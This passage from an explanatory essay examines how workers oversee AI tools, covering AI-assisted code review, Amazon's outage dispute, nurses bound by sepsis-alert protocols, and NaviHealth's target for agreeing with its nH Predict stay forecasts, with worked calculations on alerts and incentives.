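The best evidence against worrying is that the rates of reverts (changes that engineers later undid) and of fixes after merging stayed flat. Plausibly, the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the tools made fewer mistakes, and either would mean that the company lost little by having people read less. Still, a flat rate on twice as many pull requests means about twice as many reverts. Engineers also revert only the faults that somebody notices, so the figures don't measure how many faults got through or what share the reviewers caught.

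It is also unclear how much the mandate affected output. Output barely changed when the technology chief announced the target, but a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use. The study by He and colleagues can't separate the mandate's effect from that of any other company-wide changes at the time.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) conducted 24 interviews and surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent 6–10 hours a week reviewing. Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This could be a sensible division of labour, in which software catches small faults and people judge whether a change should be made. Similarly, 56%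 said they put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem.

But developers also described fatigue, shallow reviews, and reviews that nobody did. Some authors submitted AI-written code without taking much responsibility for it, so the reviewer was the first person to read it properly. Developers who used AI to help them review were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. Only 9% of the people contacted responded, so the survey may overrepresent those with strong feelings about reviewing. Reviewers outside this company also complain about careless authors. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers considered low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one.

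Some reviewers respond to AI-written code by testing more. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they take, with 1 for the most. Running the code rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback fell to 6.06. Ranks don't measure how many hours anyone spent, but running code is a good way to find errors that are easy to miss when reading it.

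Managers may not notice if human review declines, because a pull request may have a long discussion even when people have read very little of the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that bot comments can make it look as if more effort went into a review than did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

Work outside code review also seems to get heavier after people adopt AI. ActivTrak, a workplace analytics company, examined 164,000 workers and found that time on email, messaging and chat more than doubled after they adopted AI tools, while focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). These are changes over time, so some workers may have turned to AI because they were getting busier. Employers also raise workloads themselves. TechSpot's *Amazon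 engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* describes teams at half their former size that had to deliver as much code as before. An animator told Huxiu that her employer wanted 18 AI-generated stickers a week, twice her previous workload, and that she had to generate 50 or 60 images to get one she could use.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents. Roytburg writes that the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting.

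Amazon disputes most of the press's interpretation of this. In a public statement, it acknowledged that one incident involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and it blamed the scale of the damage on its own systems, which let a user error spread too far.

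The reported remedy is also in dispute. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the Financial Times' report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. The evidence is stronger that Amazon tightened its rules for code changes more generally. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" with "controlled friction" for changes to the most important retail systems. In an earlier dispute about its cloud division, Amazon said it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Such rules could apply to all changes, whether or not they involved AI, which would be consistent with Amazon's denial.

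An early internal draft connected AI-assisted changes to the outages, and Amazon publicly accepts that an AI tool was involved in one of them. The special sign-off remains unproven. Even by Amazon's account, an engineer stood between the AI's bad advice and the live system, and followed the advice. Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer was rushed or could have known that the wiki was out of date. If the sign-off exists, it puts a senior engineer in the same position, and senior engineers have their own code reviews to do.

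### Reasons to hide how much the tool did

Employers reward AI use, but other people often think less of workers who rely on it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how this judgment affects workers' behaviour by hiring 450 freelancers to categorise images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. The best performers could get another session at double the pay, depending partly on a human resources specialist's evaluation. The specialist saw only accuracy for some workers, and for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI.

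Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their choice was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Being seen also lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%, because they overrode more recommendations without getting better at telling good ones from bad. They took slightly longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. The workers mainly feared looking as if they lacked confidence in their own judgement, and they had some reason to. When Almog later had returning workers rate each other, they penalised three extra adopted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

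This was a short freelance job with an AI that gave useful advice. An engineer whose manager praises heavy users might well respond the other way. But other studies also find suspicion of AI users. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments across various tasks and roles, including supervisors and subordinates, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. Atlassian, a software company, had 961 US knowledge workers evaluate the same email and concluded that being honest about AI gets people labelled lazy.

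The two pressures can coexist because the employer reads the usage logs, while colleagues and supervisors judge the work and whatever the worker says about it. The safest course for a worker is then to keep logged use high and say little about what the tool did. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* reports that white-collar workers hide how much they rely on tools their bosses told them to adopt. Huxiu mentions employees who do the opposite, passing off proposals they wrote themselves as AI-generated because their managers won't approve them otherwise. These are press accounts, but Almog cites a 2025 study by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake.

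If engineers do the same, reviewers lose information they could use. The people surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* ran code more often when they knew an AI had written it, but reviewers can't make that adjustment if the author doesn't tell them. The employer will also overestimate the tool if people quietly fix its bad output or credit it with work they did by hand.

At a company where 90% of changes carry an AI label, though, a reviewer learns little from the label. Knowing which parts the author read, ran and understood would be more useful, but a worker who is behind on the leaderboard and worried about looking dependent on the tool has good reason to be vague about that. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review before they submit a change, which would spare the reviewer some of the obvious faults but wouldn't show whether the author had read the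 code.

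## Nurses who must act on sepsis alerts

In some hospitals, a protocol fixes what staff do after a sepsis alert, so a nurse who distrusts the alert may need a doctor's permission to disregard it. A software engineer can usually reject AI-written code she distrusts without asking anyone.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection that causes inflammation throughout the body and damages the organs. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it, according to official figures in Cleveland Clinic's *Sepsis Champions Develop 'Code Sepsis' to Improve Patient Care*. Early antibiotics save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise because it can start in many ways. Gabriel Wardi, who directs hospital sepsis care at UC San Diego Health, spent years trying to get electronic records to flag patients at risk. The early alerts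 were wrong almost all the time, according to UC San Diego's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care*.

### How an alert becomes an order

Older alerts follow fixed rules. A typical one fires when a patient has at least two signs of inflammation and one sign that an organ is failing. Signs that concern staff at Cleveland Clinic include a heart rate above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute and an abnormal temperature or white blood cell count. Patients waking from anaesthesia can show some of these without an infection, so the clinic doesn't run all its ward alerts in procedural areas and relies on nurses there to raise the alarm.

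Newer alerts use machine learning. Developers train a model on the records of past patients. The model then combines a new patient's history, vital signs and test results into a risk score. The score changes as staff enter new data, and an alert appears when the score crosses a threshold.

A sepsis alert is only a prediction. The hospital's protocol turns it into an order, often by setting a default. In Houston Methodist's *Nursing Sepsis Management* (2023), a set of nursing orders for suspected sepsis, the box for two blood cultures is already ticked, with a note to untick it if they were done in the past 24 hours. Disagreeing with such an order takes a deliberate step that accepting it does not, and the hospital decides who may take that step.

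### Melissa Beebe draws blood

Melissa Beebe is a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. When an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, she was sure it was wrong because the algorithm wasn't accounting for the patient's leukaemia, which can cause an abnormal white cell count without infection. She still drew the patient's blood, because the hospital's rules required nurses to follow the protocol for every flagged patient. She could override the alert only with a physician's approval, and she risked discipline if she turned out to be wrong. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relates the case from a Wall Street Journal report.

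Beebe knew enough to judge the alert, but someone else had the power to override it. A wrong override could also get her disciplined, while a needless blood test would have no consequences for her.

Still, there are decent reasons for the rule. A blood test is cheap and fairly safe, cancer patients catch infections easily, and untreated sepsis can kill quickly. NSO's *Nurse case study*, published by a company that insures nurses, describes a patient with pneumonia and sepsis who got antibiotics seven hours after reaching the hospital. A nurse who lost their temper with the emergency physician and the charge nurse over the apparent lack of urgency got a reprimand the next day. A protocol that ordered tests automatically might have got this patient treated sooner, without the nurse having to argue for it. So although protocols can limit what nurses decide, they can also help nurses get slow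 colleagues to act.

### Adam Hart refuses

Adam Hart was helping out in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys weren't coping, so he warned that a large amount of fluid could back up into her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and insisted, but Hart refused. A physician overheard them and changed the order. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the doctor chose dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. Perrone (2025), in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, writes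 that the patient got a slow infusion of fluids instead of the large dose. A hospital spokesperson wouldn't comment on the case but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgement and doesn't supersede it.

Neither account mentions any punishment, but Hart could only decline to give the fluids himself. He had no authority to change the order, and if no doctor had been within earshot, the charge nurse could presumably have asked somebody else to give them.

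The alert in Hart's case may well have been right, since low blood pressure is a common sign of severe sepsis and dialysis catheters are a known source of bloodstream infections. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, and a more accurate alert would not have fixed that. Beebe, by contrast, doubted the prediction, though the order itself was fairly harmless.

This difference matters for how a penalty affects patients. Let *q* be the chance, in the nurse's judgement, that the patient has sepsis. Let *c* be the harm of following the protocol if the patient doesn't have it, and *L* the harm of not following it if the patient does. Following the protocol is better for the patient when *qL* > (1 − *q*)*c*, or

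*q* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Now suppose that the hospital punishes an override that turns out to be wrong, and that the nurse weighs this penalty, *D*, equally with harm to the patient. She will follow the protocol whenever

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *L* + *D*)

In an invented example, a blood test has a *c* of 1 and an *L* of 99, so it is worth doing if the chance of sepsis is above 1%. A penalty of 100 lowers that threshold to 0.5%, which hardly changes what anyone does. For a risky treatment, *c* and *L* are both 100. The nurse should then follow the protocol only if the chance of sepsis is above 50%, but with the same penalty she follows it above 33%. At 40%, she gives a treatment that she expects to do more harm than good. A hospital could therefore reasonably require the blood test but let whoever is at the bedside decide whether to give fluids.

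### How many nurses can't override

The most quoted figure comes from a survey by National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the US, which received responses from over 2,300 registered nurses and members between 18 January and 4 March 2024. In facilities that score patients to predict their outcome, their risk of a complication or whether they are on schedule for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their clinical judgement.

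Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* reported that these nurses "cannot override the prediction", but a nurse who is unable to edit a score may still be free to ignore it. The scores also cover much more than sepsis, so the 40% doesn't measure how many nurses are in Beebe's position.

The union also has a stake in the results. It released the survey while calling for an immediate pause on new AI in healthcare, and its affiliates were bargaining over the same technology. It represents about 225,000 nurses, so about 1% responded, and it didn't explain in the release how it chose them. Nurses with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. The survey is good evidence that many nurses work with scores they can't correct, but weak evidence of what share of nurses do.

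### The evidence in favour of alerts

The strongest evidence for alerts comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, which Johns Hopkins University developed with the company Bayesian Health. Five hospitals in Maryland and the District of Columbia used it over two years. A 2022 *Nature Medicine* study by Roy Adams and colleagues followed more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they didn't, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. If prompt action caused the whole difference, it saved about one life for every 30 patients with sepsis. Among patients whom the system also marked as high-risk, the difference was 4.5 points, Medical Xpress (2022) reported. Patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed also got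 their first antibiotic order a median of nearly two hours sooner, according to Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

But the study was observational. It compared septic patients whose alert clinicians quickly confirmed with those whose alert clinicians dismissed, confirmed late or never addressed. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors may confirm the obvious cases fastest, and staff with time to answer alerts probably have more time for other care. Several authors also disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health.

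*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to patients in practice. In one of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. Alerts therefore probably speed up treatment, though the effect was modest in the best-designed trial.

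Staff at the TREWS hospitals could turn down alerts, so the results don't show that staff should have to obey them. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital that used TREWS. They saw the system as a second pair of eyes, and physicians said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with it. Clinicians could also question the developers and adjust how sensitive the alerts were. At their request, the system waited for a sign of organ trouble that they could verify at the bedside. Across the five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed only 38% of those.

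Some interviewees worried that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even where a clinician disagreed, and that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. But the mortality figures suggest that rejecting a correct alert or responding to it late can lead to deaths, so the value of a nurse's freedom to override depends on how well she judges when to use it.

### Why most alerts are false

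Even a good alert is usually wrong if few patients have the condition. The share of alerts that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *r*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of patients who have sepsis, *s* is the share of those whom the alert flags, and *r* is the share of the other patients whom it flags by mistake.

The published figures for TREWS are enough to work this out. The system screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Researchers later identified 9,805 cases of sepsis, or 2.1% of encounters, and TREWS had flagged 82% of them. That leaves about 23,500 alerts for patients without sepsis, so *r* was about 5%. For every 10,000 patients:

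| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 171 | 38 | 209 |
| No sepsis | 502 | 9,289 | 9,791 |
| Total | 673 | 9,327 | 10,000 |

So only about a quarter of the alerts were right, although the system wrongly flagged just one in 20 of the patients without sepsis. Clinicians confirmed about 10,700 alerts, but the later count supports only about 8,000. They may have recognised real cases that the researchers' definition missed, or they may have shown automation bias by accepting some false alarms because the system had raised them.

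An older and more widely used system, the Epic Sepsis Model, did much worse in an independent test. It flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. For every 100 alerts, staff dealt with 88 false ones, while about 24 patients had sepsis and no alert. The alerts also tended to arrive late. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, so it had partly learned to detect that a clinician was already worried. Epic, the records company that makes the model, says that studies in clinical settings found it improved outcomes and that a second version performs better.

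People who see mostly false alarms start to ignore alarms or check them hastily, which hospitals call alert fatigue. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Staff who ignore alerts aren't necessarily careless, since checking them takes time from other patients. If checking an alert takes 10 minutes and 12% of alerts are correct, a nurse spends about 83 minutes checking alerts for each patient with sepsis she finds.

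The best argument for requiring staff to respond to alerts is that an ignored alert can't help anyone, but the requirement doesn't make the alerts more accurate. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, which would still make them more accurate than TREWS alerts. His complaint is partly about the work the hospital requires for each one. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), published in the union's magazine, reports that bedside staff have to evaluate every alert, and that Mitchell has to call the attending physician, and then both write a report. He can lose close to an hour to false alerts. Kaiser says that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and that they support clinicians, who still make the decisions.

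Another approach is to base alerts on signs that nurses are concerned about a patient, as the early-warning system CONCERN does. A randomised trial found that CONCERN reduced deaths, according to UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. But such a system presumably works only while nurses act on their own concern. If a rule made them do extra checks, the checks would be a weaker sign of concern, much as the query counts at MedTech Corp came to mean less.

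### Scores for speed and agreement at Kaiser's call centres

Kaiser also employs nurses who advise patients over the phone. Seven current and former nurses described this work in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (July 2026). They said managers routinely criticise nurses or bring them in for performance meetings if they spend more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time counts towards their monthly scores. Another Kaiser nurse told KFF Health News of an unwritten 12-minute limit.

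Kaiser denies this. A spokesperson told The Markup that the company doesn't use average call time to assess performance or enforce call time metrics, and that any tools in its call centres support quality assurance and have human oversight.

Pa Vue, a call-centre nurse who has represented colleagues in performance meetings, made a claim with more serious implications for oversight. She said she has seen nurses get lower scores for going against the software's recommendations based on their professional opinion. If so, this is compelled agreement, and it is harsher than at UC Davis. Beebe risked discipline only if her override turned out to be wrong, but a nurse who loses marks for any departure would lose them even when she was right.

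A limit on call time would add to the pressure, because a nurse who departs from the script usually needs longer to explain herself. Vue recalls losing marks for repeating advice to a patient she feared had heart trouble. Nurses have no contact with patients after the call, so they rarely find out whether they were right and have little chance to learn when the software is wrong.

Nobody has shown that patients were harmed. A public records request in 2024 found no complaints to the state's regulator about Kaiser's call times, though patients might not know that a nurse had cut their advice short. The California Nurses Association was about to negotiate a contract for 25,000 Kaiser nurses, and several of the nurses quoted were union representatives. The nurses' accounts and Kaiser's denial can both be fully right only if managers bring up call times without a policy that requires it.

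### What nurses have won by bargaining

Nurses' unions now regularly raise AI in contract talks. National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024) calls for a nurse in Beebe's position to have the right to override AI when this is clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge". Most of the contracts that unions have signed do not go this far.

On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises the AI agreement in one line, describing its purpose as "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". That line doesn't mention refusing a tool, overriding it or discipline. Protecting clinical judgement might include a right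 to override, but a nurse arguing with a supervisor about an alert would want that right stated explicitly.

National Nurses United has published technology clauses from other contracts that are more specific. They say technology may not limit a nurse's "full exercise of clinical judgment" in assessing patients or in planning and carrying out their care, and they describe technology as a source of "information and options" for clinical decisions. This comes close to a right to override, because a nurse may decide against information but not against an order. The clauses don't let her refuse to use the tool, and they don't mention discipline, although union contracts usually require a fair reason for it.

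They do state that clinicians stay accountable for their decisions. That's reasonable if nurses actually decide. But if a supervisor can still insist on the protocol, the nurse becomes a "moral crumple zone", accountable for a decision she doesn't control.

Other agreements give nurses a say before a hospital adopts a tool. Mission Hospital's 2024 contract in North Carolina bars it from using AI without the union's approval, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. Contracts at 17 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare promise nurses a say in how the hospitals introduce new technology, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, writes that nurses at South Shore University Hospital in New York can review AI before the hospital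 introduces it.

| Agreement or demand | Say before a tool arrives | Override by a nurse | Protection from discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny General, published summary | Not mentioned | Possibly implied | Not mentioned |
| Published National Nurses United clauses | Not mentioned | Largely | Not mentioned |
| Mission Hospital | Union approval | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| South Shore | Review by nurses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
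| National Nurses United's demand | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unions have a practical reason to bargain over refusal. A single nurse can't easily opt out of an alert that appears in a record the whole ward shares, but a union can keep the alert out of the hospital. Once the tool is in use, though, a right to be consulted does little to help a nurse who disagrees with it during a night shift.

Nurses at Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles got an explicit right to override software, though only on staffing, not treatment. Their employer was introducing software that rates how much care each patient needs, which determines how many nurses work a shift. The nurses demanded to bargain and were preparing to picket when management issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of care needed. Allysha Shin, one of the nurses involved, said it was now up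 to them to enforce the memo.

Enforcement is a weak point elsewhere too. Kaiser's contract with the California Nurses Association requires the company to notify nurses about new technology, but the union says the notice sometimes doesn't come, so it asks members to report any new tools they see. Kaiser reached an agreement on AI with another group of unions in 2025. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive effort of its kind by a major healthcare employer. A right to be heard might achieve more than another notice requirement at Kaiser too, if managers listen before they commit to a tool.

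Beebe used such a right at UC Davis in 2023, when the hospital introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. Her union's contract let her ask for a formal discussion before the rollout. She felt that managers had few clear answers and saw the nurses as resistant to technology. The hospital went ahead with a pilot, using the device alongside its existing monitors, and dropped it after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients much faster than the sensor did. That comparison was possible because nurses were still watching the patients themselves.

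## Insurance staff told to stay close to an algorithm's forecast

The evidence of compelled agreement at Kaiser's call centres was one nurse's account, but reporters found a written agreement target at NaviHealth, a company that manages patients' care for health insurers. One employee's goals for 2023 included keeping patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had forecast.

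NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Many members go from hospital to a nursing home for a few weeks of rehabilitation. The plan pays while they need daily skilled care, so someone has to decide when that need has ended. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

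The reporters, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, published four stories in 2023, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. Patients and families sued UnitedHealth that November in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*.

### The forecast and the people who use it

The algorithm, nH Predict, compares a new patient with similar ones among 6 million earlier patients. A staff member enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to use the toilet. The resulting report estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how well they will recover and how many days they will stay. In one case that STAT describes, the algorithm forecast a 17-day stay for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing.

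Several former employees told STAT that the algorithm helped them understand what patients were likely to need. But the length of a stay depends on money and family as well as health. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out that some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay, and an algorithm trained on their stays learns from those departures too. A forecast based on typical patients will also be too short for sicker ones. In 2023 NaviHealth couldn't point STAT to any peer-reviewed study of the forecasts' accuracy.

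Care coordinators, mostly licensed nurses and therapists, work with nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February with sworn statements from managers, gives the company's account of their job. About 1,500 coordinators follow patients in nursing homes. They collect records, talk to patients and facilities, and plan for the move home. nH Predict helps them schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs the care, although the company says coordinators make the final decision on the dates. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and the only staff who can deny coverage.

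On this account, a coordinator who thinks a forecast is too short can approve more days without anyone else's agreement. But the former employees who spoke to STAT said that they had to request extensions and that most of their requests failed. Practice may have changed since 2023, so it is hard to say how much causal power coordinators had while the 1% target was in force.

### What the company concedes and what it disputes

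According to the internal documents that STAT obtained, the target was 3% in 2022 and less than 1% in 2023. Former employees said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing it, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One said the forecast had become "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

NaviHealth fired one of them, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, in spring 2023. She said she had missed several goals, including the one for length of stay, and had filed paperwork late because of her caseload. Her dismissal is therefore weaker evidence of pressure to follow the forecast than it would be if she had missed only the length-of-stay goal.

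STAT also found a training document with replies for coordinators to use when a nursing home objected to a discharge. If a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, the coordinator was supposed to explain that the forecast was based on similar patients across the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is a good way for a person to check a forecast, provided that person is free to accept the answer.

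NaviHealth did not deny that the target existed, but it disputed what happened to coordinators who missed it. Its spokesperson told STAT that the 1% drew on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The spokesperson said that if a coordinator missed the target, supervisors would look into the reasons. UnitedHealth said it was false that NaviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care.

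In the 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group argues more broadly that nH Predict is a planning aid and that only physicians deny coverage, by applying Medicare's criteria. Its lawyers add that medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny a patient admission to a nursing home. The sworn declaration they cite makes a slightly weaker claim. It also discloses that, from 2019 until May 2023, staff were supposed to run an nH Predict report when they referred an admission request to a medical director. It is unclear why they would run the report if physicians weren't meant to consider it.

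### One per cent of a caseload

NaviHealth's 1% target applied to patients' stays overall, not to each stay. The goals document set a variance of "<1% overall", and STAT explains that 10 patients with forecasts adding up to 100 days could stay for 101 days between them. *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' prize page for the series, also calls it an overall target. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, which is easy to misread as a limit on each stay. Hardly any nursing home could meet such a limit, because 1% of a 20-day forecast is about five hours.

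If *F* is the total of the forecasts on a coordinator's list and *S* is the total number of days that the patients stay, the target is

(*S* − *F*) / *F* < 1%

Suppose 10 patients are each forecast to stay 10 days, and their combined stays can exceed the forecast by only 1 day. If one patient needs 16 days because she is still on intravenous antibiotics, the other nine must leave a combined total of at least 5 days early, even though her infection does nothing to speed their recovery.

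Under the 2023 document, short stays also counted, in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. Taken literally, this rewards coordinators for some bad outcomes. If a patient with a 20-day forecast goes back to hospital on day 4, the other patients on the coordinator's list can use the remaining 16 days. The 2022 document didn't mention short stays. If they didn't count that year, the change from 3% to 1% tightened the target less than it seems.

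Chance also affects whether a coordinator meets the 1% limit. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 30%. The standard deviation of the average over *n* patients is then 30%/√*n*. One coordinator in STAT's reporting had 27 patients at a time. If each stayed 17 days, about 48 would finish in a month, giving a standard deviation of 4.3%. This coordinator would exceed the limit in about four months out of ten by chance alone. To have a 90% chance of meeting it in any given month, they would have to bring the average stay about 4.5% below the forecast, or about three-quarters of a day on a 17-day stay.

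The 30% is invented, and over a full year the risk of missing the target by chance would fall to about one in five. But STAT reports that managers tracked the figure monthly, and the limit works as a ceiling. A coordinator worried about missing the target therefore has a reason to aim below the forecast, even if the forecast is fair.

### Why paid agreement is uninformative

An agreement target damages the evidence that a company needs in order to know how good its tool is.

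Call a forecast wrong if the patient still needs covered care when it runs out. As before, let *p* be the share of forecasts that are wrong, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. When a coordinator agrees with a forecast, the chance that it is right is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *d*)]

Suppose 20% of forecasts are wrong, so that anyone who trusted them blindly would be right 80% of the time. The table compares coordinators who are free to override with coordinators whose pay or job depends on agreeing. (These figures are made up too.)

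| | Free to override | Paid to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 5% |
| False override rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of all forecasts overridden | 12.8% | 1.1% |
| Chance that a forecast is right, if the coordinator agreed | 91% | 81% |
| Chance that a forecast is wrong, if the coordinator overrode it | 94% | 93% |

When a coordinator is free to override a forecast, their agreement raises confidence in it from 80% to 91%, but when they are paid to agree, confidence rises only to 81%, so the company learns almost nothing from their agreement. Worse, a manager who sees overrides fall from 12.8% to 1.1% may conclude that the algorithm has improved, when it is wrong as often as before.

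More surprisingly, the last row shows that the few overrides people still make under pressure are nearly as reliable in this example as those they make freely, because people mostly take the risk when a case is clear. A company with an agreement target should therefore pay close attention to whoever still disagrees. STAT reports that NaviHealth often did the opposite. In 2021, before the 1% target, coordinators marked patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics as not ready to leave, and physicians cut off payment anyway. A supervisor told staff that one of these physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

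The stays also become poor evidence of the forecast's accuracy. If a patient goes home on day 17 because payment stops, the 17-day forecast looks accurate. If NaviHealth then adds the stay to its database, later forecasts will be partly based on it.

Appeals are a better test, because outside contractors decide many of them. The plaintiffs allege, "upon information and belief", that over 90% of the denials patients challenge are reversed, and they call this a 90% error rate. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure from a study of a different kind of insurance. If both numbers were right, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win more than 18 of those appeals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Lynch told STAT that a supervisor had complained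 about the number of appeals from her patients, so staff may have felt pressure over appeals too. NaviHealth says it asks about appeals to improve its service.

### Consistency as a reason for the target

An employer could reply that employees' decisions vary too much. After the takeover, NaviHealth had many more clinical staff, and former employees told STAT that its new owner wanted to standardise their decisions. This is a reasonable aim, because two patients with the same injury shouldn't get 14 and 30 days of care because different people handled their files. For decades, some nursing homes also kept patients longer than necessary because it paid well, and many patients would rather be at home.

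But people can be consistent and wrong. For any one patient,

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a patient needs 20 days of care. Coordinators using their own judgement get this right on average, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 4 days, so their average squared error is 16. If they all follow a forecast of 17 days, their estimates no longer vary and the squared error falls to 3² = 9. If the forecast is 14 days, the squared error rises to 6² = 36, more than twice what it was without the forecast. Whether standardising on the forecast helps therefore depends on its accuracy, which is harder to measure when staff have a target for agreeing with it.

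A caseload target doesn't even make decisions consistent. If a coordinator has used up the spare days on one very sick patient, they have to be stricter with the next. Two identical patients could get stays of different lengths because of who else was on the coordinator's list. NaviHealth could have measured consistency by giving the same files to two coordinators who couldn't see each other's answers. It could then have trained coordinators on the kinds of cases where they disagreed, without telling anyone to match the algorithm.

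### Where the Lokken case stands

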